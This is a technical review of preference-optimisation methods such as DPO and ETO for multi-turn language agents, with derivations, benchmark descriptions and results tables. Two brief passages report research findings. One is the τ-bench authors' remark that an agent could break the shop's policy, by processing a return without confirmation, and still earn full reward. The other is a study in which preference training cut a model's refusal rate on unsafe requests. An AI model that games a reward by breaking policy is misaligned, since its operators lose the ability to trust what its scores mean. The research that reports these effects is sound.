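# Preference optimisation for language-model agents on multi-turn tasks, and how the methods are compared

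## Language agents, multi-turn tasks and the training they start from

A language agent is a language model that acts in an environment by writing actions and reading the replies. The environment may be a shop's website, a simulated house, a set of software tools or a conversation with a customer. An action and its reply make up a turn (some papers write "step"), and most tasks take several turns. Preference optimisation is a family of methods that train a model on comparisons between a better and a worse output. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), dates from 2023 and suits models that answer only once. Researchers soon began adapting it to agents and faced questions that don't arise with single answers, such as whether to compare whole attempts or single actions, and whether a gain in one environment carries over to another.

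Preference training usually follows a first stage in which the model learns to copy an expert. It is appealing largely because that first stage has weaknesses.

### A shopping task, turn by turn

WebShop is a simulated online shop in which an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a written instruction. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one such task: buy a hair growth treatment in the colour "3pc" for less than 40 dollars. The agent writes a line of reasoning and then its first action, a search for "hair growth treatment 3pc". The shop returns a page of results. In the second turn, the agent clicks on a three-piece set priced at 15.99 dollars and reads the product details. In the third, it reasons that a three-piece set needs no further choice of options and clicks "buy now". The purchase ends the task, and the environment returns a reward of 0.5. Another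 agent, with further training, runs the same search and opens the same product, but clicks the "3pcs" option before buying. It takes four turns and receives a reward of 1.0.

The state is everything the agent has seen and done so far. Before the third action it consists of the instruction, two actions and two replies. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, build each new state by appending the latest action and reply to the old one, so a state only ever grows. The policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. A trajectory is the full sequence of turns in one attempt. Since the agent controls only its own actions, the probability that a policy $\pi$ gives to a trajectory $e$, for an instruction $u$, is a product over those actions:

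$$\pi(e\mid u)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ the action in turn $t$, and $n$ is the number of turns. The action includes the line of reasoning.

The final reward is a number between 0 and 1 that arrives when the attempt is over. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, calculate it from the product that the agent bought:

$$r=r_{\text{type}}\cdot\frac{\text{matching attributes}+\text{matching options}+\text{price within limit}}{\text{attributes wanted}+\text{options wanted}+1}$$

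The price term is 1 or 0. The multiplier $r_{\text{type}}$ lowers the reward for the wrong kind of product, because butter and plant-based meat can share an attribute such as "cruelty-free" and even a pack size. The formula gives a reward of 0.5 when the price and one option are the only things to check and only the option is wrong. The 0.5 alone can't be used to identify the third turn as the bad one. The reward is also not a reliable substitute for a shopper's opinion. *Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment*, by Yang, Chen and Narasimhan, lists the reward's faithfulness to human evaluation among WebShop's shortcomings.

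### Copying an expert, and where it breaks

The usual first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called behavioural cloning. The model reads expert trajectories and learns to reproduce the expert's action in each state. Song and colleagues join the instruction, actions and replies into one long text, but count only the action tokens in the loss, so that the model learns to shop and not to predict the shop's pages:

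$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

"Expert" is a loose term here because, for WebShop, Song and colleagues combined a few human demonstrations with GPT-4 attempts that earned a reward above 0.7.

The gain from this stage can be large or small. In their experiments, it raised the average WebShop reward of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small and now long-outdated model, from 17.9 out of 100 to 63.1. Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, fine-tuned the much newer Qwen3.5-9B on customer-service conversations, and its success rate rose only from 16.5 to 21.7 per cent.

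One weakness of training on expert trajectories is that they contain only the states that experts reach. An agent that makes a mistake ends up in a state its training didn't cover, where it is more likely to make another, and each mistake takes it further from the states it trained on. Shi and colleagues describe this as compounding error. The underlying mismatch between the states a model trained on and those its own actions lead to is called covariate shift.

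A rough calculation shows why long tasks suffer most. Suppose an agent errs on 2 per cent of turns while it is on the expert's path, and never returns to that path after its first error. It wastes about 0.3 of a turn on average in a 5-turn task. In a 14-turn task, which is less than three times as long, it wastes about 1.9 turns, more than six times as much. Real agents sometimes recover, so this is the pessimistic case.

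Song and colleagues give an example that looks much like it. Their fine-tuned agent had to find an animal in a simulated building. It looked twice around a living room with no animal in it, then selected a finger painting that it had just ruled out in its reasoning, and received a reward of 0.

There is also some experimental evidence that the source of the states matters. In *ALFWorld*, Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) trained two identical small agents on household tasks with the same number of episodes. One copied fixed demonstrations, while the other learned by DAgger, in which the learner acts and an expert supplies the right action for each state the learner reaches. The researchers then tested both agents on a visual version of the tasks. The DAgger agent completed 19 per cent of tasks in familiar rooms and 10 per cent in new rooms, compared with 6 and 5 per cent for the agent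 that copied demonstrations. The scores are low, the model is small and old, and the switch to visual tasks complicates the comparison, but the direction of the difference fits the theory.

### Learning from fresh attempts, or from pairs

DAgger needs an expert on call. Reinforcement learning makes do with the reward. The agent attempts tasks with its current policy, the environment scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in well-rewarded attempts more probable. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, give the basic update as

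$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\left[r(e)\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

where $J$ is the expected reward. Every action in an attempt gets the same push, whether or not it contributed to the outcome. The gain over copying is twofold: the model finds out which of its own habits fail, and it practises in the states that those habits produce.

Training of this kind, on fresh attempts by the current model, is called online reinforcement learning. The two main algorithms for language agents are PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). PPO clips each update to limit how far the policy can move at once. GRPO also clips updates, but it samples several attempts from the same starting point and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. Chen and Yuille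 found this happened on many tool-use problems with groups of four.

Online reinforcement learning is slow because each update changes the policy. The old attempts no longer represent it, so the agent has to play through whole tasks again. On customer-service conversations with the 9-billion-parameter model, Chen and Yuille found that a training step of GRPO took 13.6 times as long as a step of supervised fine-tuning. Keeping long training runs going also took engineering work. Xi and colleagues had to fix a memory leak in one science simulator's internal clock and rewrite its start-up routine so that many copies could run in parallel.

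Training on preference pairs takes less compute because no environment has to run while the model trains. Each pair has two outputs for the same task or state, one marked as the winner and one as the loser. The two hair-treatment purchases would make a pair, with the four-turn trajectory as the winner. DPO raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, measured against a reference policy. This policy is a frozen copy of the model that limits how far training moves the model from its starting point. Chen and Yuille's version, which compares single actions, used 1.6 times as much compute per step as supervised fine-tuning.

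That figure makes the general case look somewhat better than it is. Their losing actions are single actions that the model writes but never carries out, whereas a losing trajectory requires running the agent through the task at least once. The saving also comes with narrower coverage, which leaves covariate shift at least partly unresolved. Chen and Yuille acknowledge that their pairs exist only at states in the expert data, so the method cannot discover the states that the agent's own longer behaviour would lead to.

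### The test environments

Three environments carried most of the early work. The table gives the sizes that Song and colleagues chose and Shi and colleagues took over.

| Environment | Training tasks | Seen test tasks | Unseen test tasks | Turns per expert trajectory | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 1,938 | 200 | none | 4.9 | graded, 0 to 1 |
| ScienceWorld | 1,483 | 194 | 241 | 14.4 | graded by subgoals, 0 to 1 |
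| ALFWorld | 3,321 | 140 | 134 | 10.1 | 0 or 1 |

WebShop holds 1.18 million products from Amazon and 12,087 instructions written by crowd workers. The trajectories in the table are short by human standards. Expert shoppers in the original study visited an average of 11.3 pages per task and found a fully matching product only 59.6 per cent of the time.

*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) is a text simulation of primary-school science experiments, such as melting a substance or wiring a circuit. Each of its 30 tasks has between 2 and 15 optional subgoals, such as turning on the stove, and meeting them raises the score. *State2State* (2026) counts only a perfect result, so ScienceWorld figures from different papers may not measure the same thing. ALFWorld, a text version of a household simulator, has six types of task, such as heating a potato and putting it on the countertop,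 and gives no partial credit.

More recent work has moved towards tasks involving tools, customers and real websites. In the retail part of τ-bench, a language model plays a customer with a request, and the agent has a written policy to follow and 15 tools for reading and changing the shop's database. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, give a reward of 1 only if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent has told the customer everything necessary. They acknowledge that an agent could break the policy by processing a return without asking for confirmation and still receive the reward. When they ran each of the 115 retail tasks repeatedly, GPT-4o, then a leading model, solved about 61 per cent in a single try, but only about 25 per cent in all of eight tries. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, which adds 114 telecoms tasks in which the customer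 can also use tools.

In *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) recorded people carrying out 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, with an average of 7.3 actions per task. The agent predicts one action at a time and is given the correct history before each prediction, even if its earlier predictions were wrong. Errors therefore cannot compound, and a high step score is weak evidence of how well an agent copes with its own mistakes. One of their models got 52.0 per cent of steps right, but got every step right in 5.2 per cent of tasks.

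*StableToolBench* tests how well agents use online software tools. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that only 44.4 per cent of calls to the tools in an older benchmark still succeeded. They therefore stored past responses and had a language model imitate the missing ones. They kept 765 solvable tasks out of 1,100, and GPT-4 judges whether the agent's answer solves each one. A later version, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), adds a score for whether the final answer meets the user's request. Chen and Yuille appear to use the benchmark only to check a single tool call against the expert's, and their accuracies above 90 per cent are not comparable with the judge's pass rates.

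In SOTOPIA, two agents converse as characters with private social goals, such as getting a good price in a sale. A language model then rates from 0 to 10 how far each character achieved its goal. The reward depends on the model's judgement because there is no database to check the outcome against.

### What the scores mean

A "seen" test set holds new tasks of a familiar kind, while an "unseen" set deliberately departs from the training data, to a degree that varies between benchmarks. In ALFWorld, seen tasks take place in rooms from the training set with the objects moved around, and unseen tasks take place in new rooms. In ScienceWorld's unseen set, an agent that practised boiling water may have to boil lead. ScienceWorld's seen set also includes some unfamiliar substances, animals and plants, because Song and colleagues used the original development set, where Wang and colleagues had deliberately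 placed them. Mind2Web separates new tasks, new websites and whole new domains. One model got 52.0 per cent of steps right on new tasks, 38.9 per cent on new websites and 39.6 per cent in new domains, so most of the difficulty seems to come from an unfamiliar site.

Two measures recur in the literature. Mean reward is the average final reward over all test tasks, usually multiplied by 100, and success rate is the share of tasks that the agent completes. Some comparisons also count wins, losses and ties against a baseline. Mean reward and success rate coincide on ALFWorld, but on other benchmarks one can rise while the other falls. In the WebShop paper, adding reinforcement learning to an imitation-trained agent raised mean reward from 59.9 to 62.4 but lowered the success rate from 29.1 to 28.7 per cent. The agent visited about half as many pages as before and chose the right options less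 often.

In ScienceWorld, an attempt can succeed without earning the full reward, because the environment declares success when the attempt reaches a preset condition. This explains how Song and colleagues' fine-tuned agent could have a success rate of 73.5 per cent on unseen tasks but a mean reward of 53.0. Its mean reward was 14 points lower on unseen tasks than on seen ones, while its success rate was 3 points higher.

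The test sets are also small. On ALFWorld, the same fine-tuning gave 60.0 per cent on seen tasks and 67.2 per cent on unseen ones. Each set has about 140 tasks, so each figure has a standard error of roughly 4 points, and the 7-point gap could well be due to chance rather than to new rooms being easier.

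## Applying DPO to a whole trajectory

DPO does not require training a separate reward model and running reinforcement learning against it, because a term that would take too much computation cancels out of the equations. Researchers disagree about whether it still cancels when an agent acts over many turns.

### The single-turn derivation

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ an answer and $r(x,y)$ the answer's reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same goal as earlier methods, which is a policy that earns a high reward without moving far from the reference policy:

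$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and $\beta$ controls how strongly that movement is penalised. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards text on which the reward is unreliable, or produce only one high-scoring answer.

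The KL divergence is the policy's average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If we put this average into the objective and collect terms, the objective becomes $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best choice is $\pi=\pi^*$. This optimal policy scales the reference policy's probability for each answer up or down according to the reward. Suppose there are only two answers, equally probable under the reference policy, with rewards of 1 and 0. The optimal policy gives the better answer a probability of 73 per cent when $\beta=1$ and more than 99.9 per cent when $\beta=0.1$.

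$Z(x)$ is the partition function, which makes the probabilities sum to one. For a real language model it is a sum over every possible answer, far too many to go through. DPO gets around this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The next ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard assumption about how rewards turn into preferences. It makes the chance that answer $y_w$ beats answer $y_l$ equal to $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference between the rewards matters. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. Putting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the probability of the recorded preferences gives the DPO loss:

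$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad \rho(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The quantity $\rho(y)$ is the answer's log-ratio.

Before training, the model equals the reference policy, so both log-ratios for any pair are 0 and the implied probability that the winner wins is 0.5. Suppose that later in training, one pair's winner has a log-ratio of +2 and its loser has one of −3. The winner is now about 7 times as probable as under the reference policy, and the loser about one-twentieth as probable. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin is $0.1\times(2+3)=0.5$, the implied win probability is $\sigma(0.5)=0.62$, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.47. The pair's weight in the next update, which is one minus the implied win probability, has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly therefore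 get the most weight. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that a simpler loss without this weight could make the model degenerate.

### Summing over turns and masking the replies

The obvious way to extend DPO to agents is to let whole attempts take the place of the two answers. The probability of a trajectory is a product over the agent's actions, so its log-ratio is a sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{traj}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{n_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)}-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{n_l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}\right)\right]$$

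The winner has $n_w$ turns and the loser has $n_l$. Suppose the two hair-treatment purchases in WebShop start with the same two actions, word for word, with log-ratios of +0.4 and +0.1. The winner's remaining two turns add +0.9 and +0.6, and the loser's last turn adds −3.5. The sums are again +2 and −3, so the loss is the same as before. The shared turns add the same amount to both sums and cancel. The loss depends only on the turns where the attempts differ, but it doesn't show which of those turns mattered.

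As in supervised fine-tuning, the loss has to leave out text that the agent didn't write, such as result pages and error messages. The environment determines the true probability of each of these replies, so that probability is the same under the trained policy and the reference policy and cancels in the ratio. But a language model also assigns its own probabilities to the replies, and these don't cancel because training changes them. Without a mask, losing attempts would train the model to assign lower probability to error messages, which doesn't help it avoid the errors.

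In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) mask the environment's replies by giving each of their tokens the label −100, which excludes them from the loss. Chen and Yuille likewise sum log-probabilities only over action tokens.

### Whether the partition function still cancels

Shi and colleagues argue that the DPO derivation breaks down over several turns. The partition function in the optimal policy depends on the state, and subtraction removes it in the single-turn case because the winning and losing responses start from the same state. In a multi-turn task, the two trajectories soon reach different states, for example when one agent clicks "buy now" and the other clicks "3pcs". Their partition functions then differ and no longer cancel. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), a paper on command-line agents, makes the same argument, calling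 standard DPO "mathematically suboptimal" for multi-turn interactions because DPO ignores the changing states.

The formula for $\pi^*$ above has only the immediate reward in its exponent, which is correct when nothing comes after the answer. Over several turns, an action that earns no immediate reward can still be good because of where it leads, so the exponent must also include the value of the next state. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derived this in *From r to Q* for a model that writes one token at a time, and Xiong and colleagues did the same for turns separated by replies from outside the model.

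Let $V(s)$ be the most that any policy can expect from state $s$ onwards, counting future rewards minus the KL penalty, and let $r_t$ be the reward in turn $t$. If the action settles what the next state will be, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

The partition functions are still here, one for each state, because $V(s_t)$ is $\beta\log Z(s_t)$. But each later state appears twice. $V(s_2)$ enters with a plus sign in the first turn and with a minus sign in the second, and the same happens at every state up to the end, where the value is zero. Adding up the turns therefore leaves

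$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(e)-V(s_1)$$

The sum telescopes, meaning its intermediate terms cancel and only the value of the starting state remains. The winning and losing trajectories begin with the same instruction, so this value cancels between them, just as $Z(x)$ did.

For example, suppose a two-turn task starts in a state with a value of 0.4. The winner's first action leads to a state with a value of 0.7, and its second earns the full reward of 1, so its scaled log-ratios are both 0.3. The loser moves to a state with a value of 0.1 and ends with a reward of 0, so its scaled log-ratios are −0.3 and −0.1. The sums are 0.6 and −0.4, which differ by 1, as the rewards do, even though the two attempts passed through states with very different values.

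Shi and colleagues define the task so that the current state and action determine the next state, which is the condition that telescoping needs. They also discount later rewards, which stops the unweighted sum from telescoping. If the objective multiplies both reward and penalty in turn $t$ by $\gamma^{t-1}$, weighting the log-ratios the same way makes the sum telescope again. Benchmark scores rarely involve a discount anyway. *EPO* (2025), for instance, treats ALFWorld and ScienceWorld as undiscounted tasks with one reward at the end. Shi and colleagues built a replacement loss, DMPO, to remove the partition function by another route, and they describe it as an approximation. If DMPO does better than plain DPO in an environment with fixed responses, the reason is probably not that DPO's partition function fails to cancel.

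The telescoping argument shows that the right policy minimises the loss, provided that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data cover enough attempts. It doesn't guarantee good results from a few thousand pairs. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026), which trains a tool-using planner with the summed loss, lists its coarse supervision as a limitation. An attempt may contain dozens of decisions, but the training signal is a single comparison between whole attempts.

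### What random replies add

The argument does fail when the same action in the same state can bring different replies. The agent then has to choose on the basis of the average value of the next state, while the recorded trajectory contains one particular reply. Xiong and colleagues show that an extra term appears:

$$r(e)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+V(s_1)+\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}\Big(V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\big]\Big)$$

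The last sum measures how much better or worse the replies were than the agent could have expected. This luck differs between the winning and losing trajectories, so the sum doesn't cancel.

Suppose a customer-service agent asks the same opening question in two attempts. The customer is equally likely to give a helpful answer, which leads to a state with a value of 0.7, or a vague one, which leads to a state with a value of 0.1. The starting state has a value of 0.4. The attempt with the helpful answer ends with a reward of 1, and the other ends with a reward of 0. Under the optimal policy, the scaled log-ratios sum to 0.3 for the first attempt and −0.1 for the second, a gap of 0.4. DPO, however, attributes the full reward difference of 1 to the agent's actions, even though 0.6 of it comes from the customer's answers.

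Xiong and colleagues also show that, with probability at least 0.9, the size of the luck term is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of the next state's value. If every reply is equally uncertain, this bound doubles when the number of turns quadruples. They suggest training a second network to estimate the values and using the estimates to correct the margin for luck, but leave this to future work. Adding the network would also sacrifice much of the simplicity that makes DPO attractive.

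Code interpreters are close to the deterministic ideal, since the same program usually prints the same output. So are command lines and WebShop, where the same search of the same catalogue returns the same page. Household simulators such as ALFWorld are less clear-cut. The rules are fixed, but the instruction doesn't reveal which drawer holds the object, so opening the right drawer first is the kind of luck that matters here. Conversations are furthest from the ideal, because in τ-bench and SOTOPIA a language model writes the other side's lines and can respond differently each time.

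Online reinforcement learning avoids this problem, at least in principle, because it averages out luck over many fresh attempts. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) applies it to customer-service tasks with a simulated user.

There is little direct evidence on how much harm the luck term does. On τ-bench's retail tasks, Chen and Yuille trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 with ETO, a method that applies DPO to whole successful and failed attempts. The model's success rate averaged 20.9 per cent over three runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points, compared with 21.7 per cent from supervised fine-tuning. Chen and Yuille attribute this result to the high variance of learning from full trajectories. The simulated customer's random replies could well contribute, but they can't be the whole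 explanation, because the 2- and 4-billion-parameter models faced the same kind of customer. With those models, ETO beat supervised fine-tuning by 10 points or more, and the standard deviation was only about 2 points.

### Mathematics with a code interpreter

Xiong and colleagues tested the summed loss in the setting where the theory best supports it. Their agents solve mathematics problems by reasoning, writing Python code and reading its output, for up to six rounds. They tested four models, all now old, with 7 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K (1,319 school-level word problems) and MATH (5,000 harder problems).

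The researchers first trained each model on up to 510,000 worked solutions. They then split 60,000 new training problems into three sets and ran three rounds of preference training. In each round they collected 30 attempts per problem, 20 from the current model and 10 from the previous one, and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They threw out attempts in which the model ignored a bug but still gave the known answer. For each problem with both right and wrong attempts, they picked one of each at random to form a preference pair, which gave 15,000 to 20,000 pairs per round. After every round, the newly trained model became the reference policy.

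They also trained with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single attempts marked good or bad and needs no pairs. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K, then MATH. "Winners only" means further fine-tuning on correct attempts.

| Model | Fine-tuned start | Winners only | DPO, no mask | DPO, masked | KTO, no mask | KTO, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1 7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 79.2 / 47.3 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 | 80.6 / 49.0 | 82.1 / 49.5 |
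| CodeGemma-1.1 7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 78.8 / 48.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 | 80.2 / 48.6 | 81.6 / 49.6 |
| Mistral-v0.3 7B | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 43.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 | 81.3 / 46.3 | 81.7 / 46.7 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 84.2 / 52.6 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 | 85.4 / 52.9 | 86.1 / 54.5 |

Masked DPO improved on the fine-tuned model it started from by 2.2 to 6.4 points. It also beat training on winning attempts alone in every case, so the losing attempts contained useful information. Adding the mask raised scores by 1.1 to 2.5 points for DPO and 0.4 to 1.6 points for KTO. Some of these differences are small compared with the standard error of about 1 point on GSM8K, but all sixteen comparisons favour the mask, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

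The choice of reference policy mattered more than the mask. When Gemma-1.1 kept its original reference policy through all three rounds, masked DPO reached only 79.9 per cent on GSM8K and 48.0 on MATH, below unmasked DPO with an updated reference. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy, $\beta$, worked best at an intermediate value. Setting it to 0.1 gave 83.9 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 81.7 for 0.01 and 82.8 for 0.5. With the lowest value, the model gained most in the first round, but its attempts then became less varied and it gained less from later rounds.

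Preference training seems to have made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, without enabling them to solve many new ones. When Xiong and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of $n$ attempts was right, the preference-trained models did better than the fine-tuned models only for small $n$. Beyond 16 attempts, the two did about equally well.

This drop in variety is a serious drawback for agents that make many attempts and keep the best. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) observed it when they applied the same loss function to software repair in *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization*, and they added a term that rewards varied behaviour. Their derivation also assumes deterministic replies. They tested their agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports, allowing up to 200 turns per attempt. A 30-billion-parameter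 model rose from 43.8 per cent after fine-tuning to 49.8 with the DPO version and 51.6 with the KTO version. A 106-billion-parameter model rose only from 51.5 per cent to 52.5 with DPO and 53.5 with KTO, which Yu and colleagues think is due to the more economical fine-tuning technique they used for it.

### When the winner becomes less probable too

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. In the worked pair these were +2 and −3. If they had been −1 and −6, the margin would still be 0.5 and the loss would be the same, but the winner would be only 37 per cent as probable as before training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when the probability of the preferred output falls even though the loss is also falling.

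To see where the lost probability goes, Razin and colleagues trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. After training to prefer "Yes" to "No", Llama-3-8B's probability for "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. This was harmless because the probability moved to variants such as "yes". But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of responses to unsafe requests, with refusals as the preferred responses, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent.

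Razin and colleagues trace the fall in the winner's probability to pairs whose two outputs have similar internal representations in the model. Lowering the loser's probability then lowers the winner's too. Removing the pairs with the most similar outputs from the safety data prevented the damage. This is worrying for agents because two attempts at the same task often share most of their text, though Razin and colleagues didn't test agents. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also names similarity as a cause, and reports that both probabilities fell on test data as well as in training.

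Some decline in the winners' probability is to be expected even when training goes well. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues point out that the log-ratio of the new policy to the reference policy, averaged over the reference policy's own outputs, equals minus the KL divergence between the reference policy and the new one. This average starts at zero and becomes negative as the new policy moves away from the reference. If the reference policy has learned to copy the winners, the winners are typical of its outputs, so their average probability must fall too. This applies to an agent that first copies expert trajectories and then trains on pairs in which the same trajectories win. The problem also occurs with other methods. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes search agents trained with GRPO in which the probability of correct trajectories first stagnates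 and then falls, until training collapses.

A common remedy is to add the fine-tuning loss on the winner to the DPO loss, which directly supports the winner's probability. Results conflict on whether this improves accuracy. Chen and Yuille, whose method compares single actions, found the extra term essential. Without it, their 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on tool calls fell from 90.9 to 72.5 per cent. Xiong and colleagues found that the term kept the winners more probable but lowered Gemma-1.1's accuracy on GSM8K from 83.9 to 81.7 per cent. It helped only when they cut the initial fine-tuning to 100 steps, in which case it raised accuracy after one round from 57.8 to 61.0 per cent.

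The source of the winners may explain part of the conflict. Chen and Yuille's winners are an expert's actions, which the model might not have chosen itself. Xiong and colleagues' winners are attempts by the current model or its predecessor, so the winner and loser both start out fairly probable. They argue that this keeps the push against the loser from outweighing the push towards the winner, as long as the learning rate is low. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the model's reasoning collapsed within a few training steps, but at less than half that rate, training was stable and accuracy rose.

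## Collecting winning and losing trajectories

DPO on whole trajectories needs two attempts at the same task, one better than the other. The better attempt can come from the expert trajectories used in the first stage of training, and the worse one from the agent's own attempt at the task. Song and colleagues turned this idea into a training loop called exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), which later papers often use as a baseline.

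### The ETO loop

ETO begins with supervised fine-tuning on expert trajectories and then repeats four steps:

1. Freeze a copy of the current agent to serve as the reference policy.
2. Have the agent attempt each training task once, and record the final rewards.
3. Compare each attempt with the expert trajectory for the same task. The trajectory with the higher reward becomes the winner and the other becomes the loser. Discard the pair if the rewards are equal.
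4. Train the agent on the remaining pairs with the DPO loss.

A "failure" here is any attempt that earns a lower reward than the expert's, even if it earns partial credit. The agent's attempt can also earn a higher reward than the expert's, because WebShop's GPT-4 demonstrations didn't need a full reward to be included.

In ALFWorld, where the reward is 0 or 1, a successful expert trajectory yields a pair only if the agent fails the same task. An agent that solved 80 per cent of the 3,321 training tasks would produce about 660 pairs, and a better agent would produce fewer.

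Song and colleagues ran two rounds of the loop on WebShop and ScienceWorld and one on ALFWorld. They set the DPO learning rate to 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate they used for fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning, rejection sampling and PPO as baselines

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the main alternative that needs no losing attempts. The agent attempts the training tasks, and the researchers add its successful attempts to the expert trajectories and fine-tune the model on the enlarged set. Song and colleagues compared ETO with this method and with PPO. They also ran the fine-tuned agent ten times on each test task and counted only its best attempt. The table gives mean rewards out of 100 for agents built on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

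| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld seen | ScienceWorld unseen | ALFWorld seen | ALFWorld unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Fine-tuning, best of ten | 63.8 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| Rejection sampling | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO has the highest score in every column, but some of its gains over fine-tuning are more convincing than others. On unseen ALFWorld tasks, ETO solved 97 of 134 and fine-tuning solved 90, a difference that could be chance. The 12-point gain in reward on unseen ScienceWorld tasks is more convincing because two other models improved by similar amounts, Llama-2-13B from 57.6 to 68.6 and Mistral-7B from 52.2 to 62.5. But the Llama-2-7B agent's success rate on those tasks rose only from 73.5 to 78.2 per cent, so much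 of the extra reward seems to come from subgoals and not from finishing more tasks.

The best-of-ten result may explain why rejection sampling gained so little. With ten tries at each seen ALFWorld task, the fine-tuned agent solved 87 of 140, compared with 84 in a single try. It apparently made much the same mistakes each time, so its successful attempts would have added little to the expert data.

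PPO's fall from 60.0 to 22.1 on the same tasks looks like a failed training run, so it is poor evidence of what well-tuned online reinforcement learning can do. Song and colleagues attribute the fall to the instability of reinforcement learning, particularly when the only reward is 0 or 1.

### Why later rounds make the agent worse

The loop soon stops helping. On WebShop and ScienceWorld, scores rose for two rounds and then declined from around the third. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and after the second the agent did worse than the fine-tuned model it started from.

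Song and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. The expert trajectories stay the same in every round and the agent repeats the same training tasks, so the pairs are limited in number and variety. They think ALFWorld suffers more because its reward doesn't distinguish near misses from complete failures. The main results stop at the round where each environment's scores peaked. Song and colleagues describe no separate validation set for choosing that round, so the published gains may be slightly overstated.

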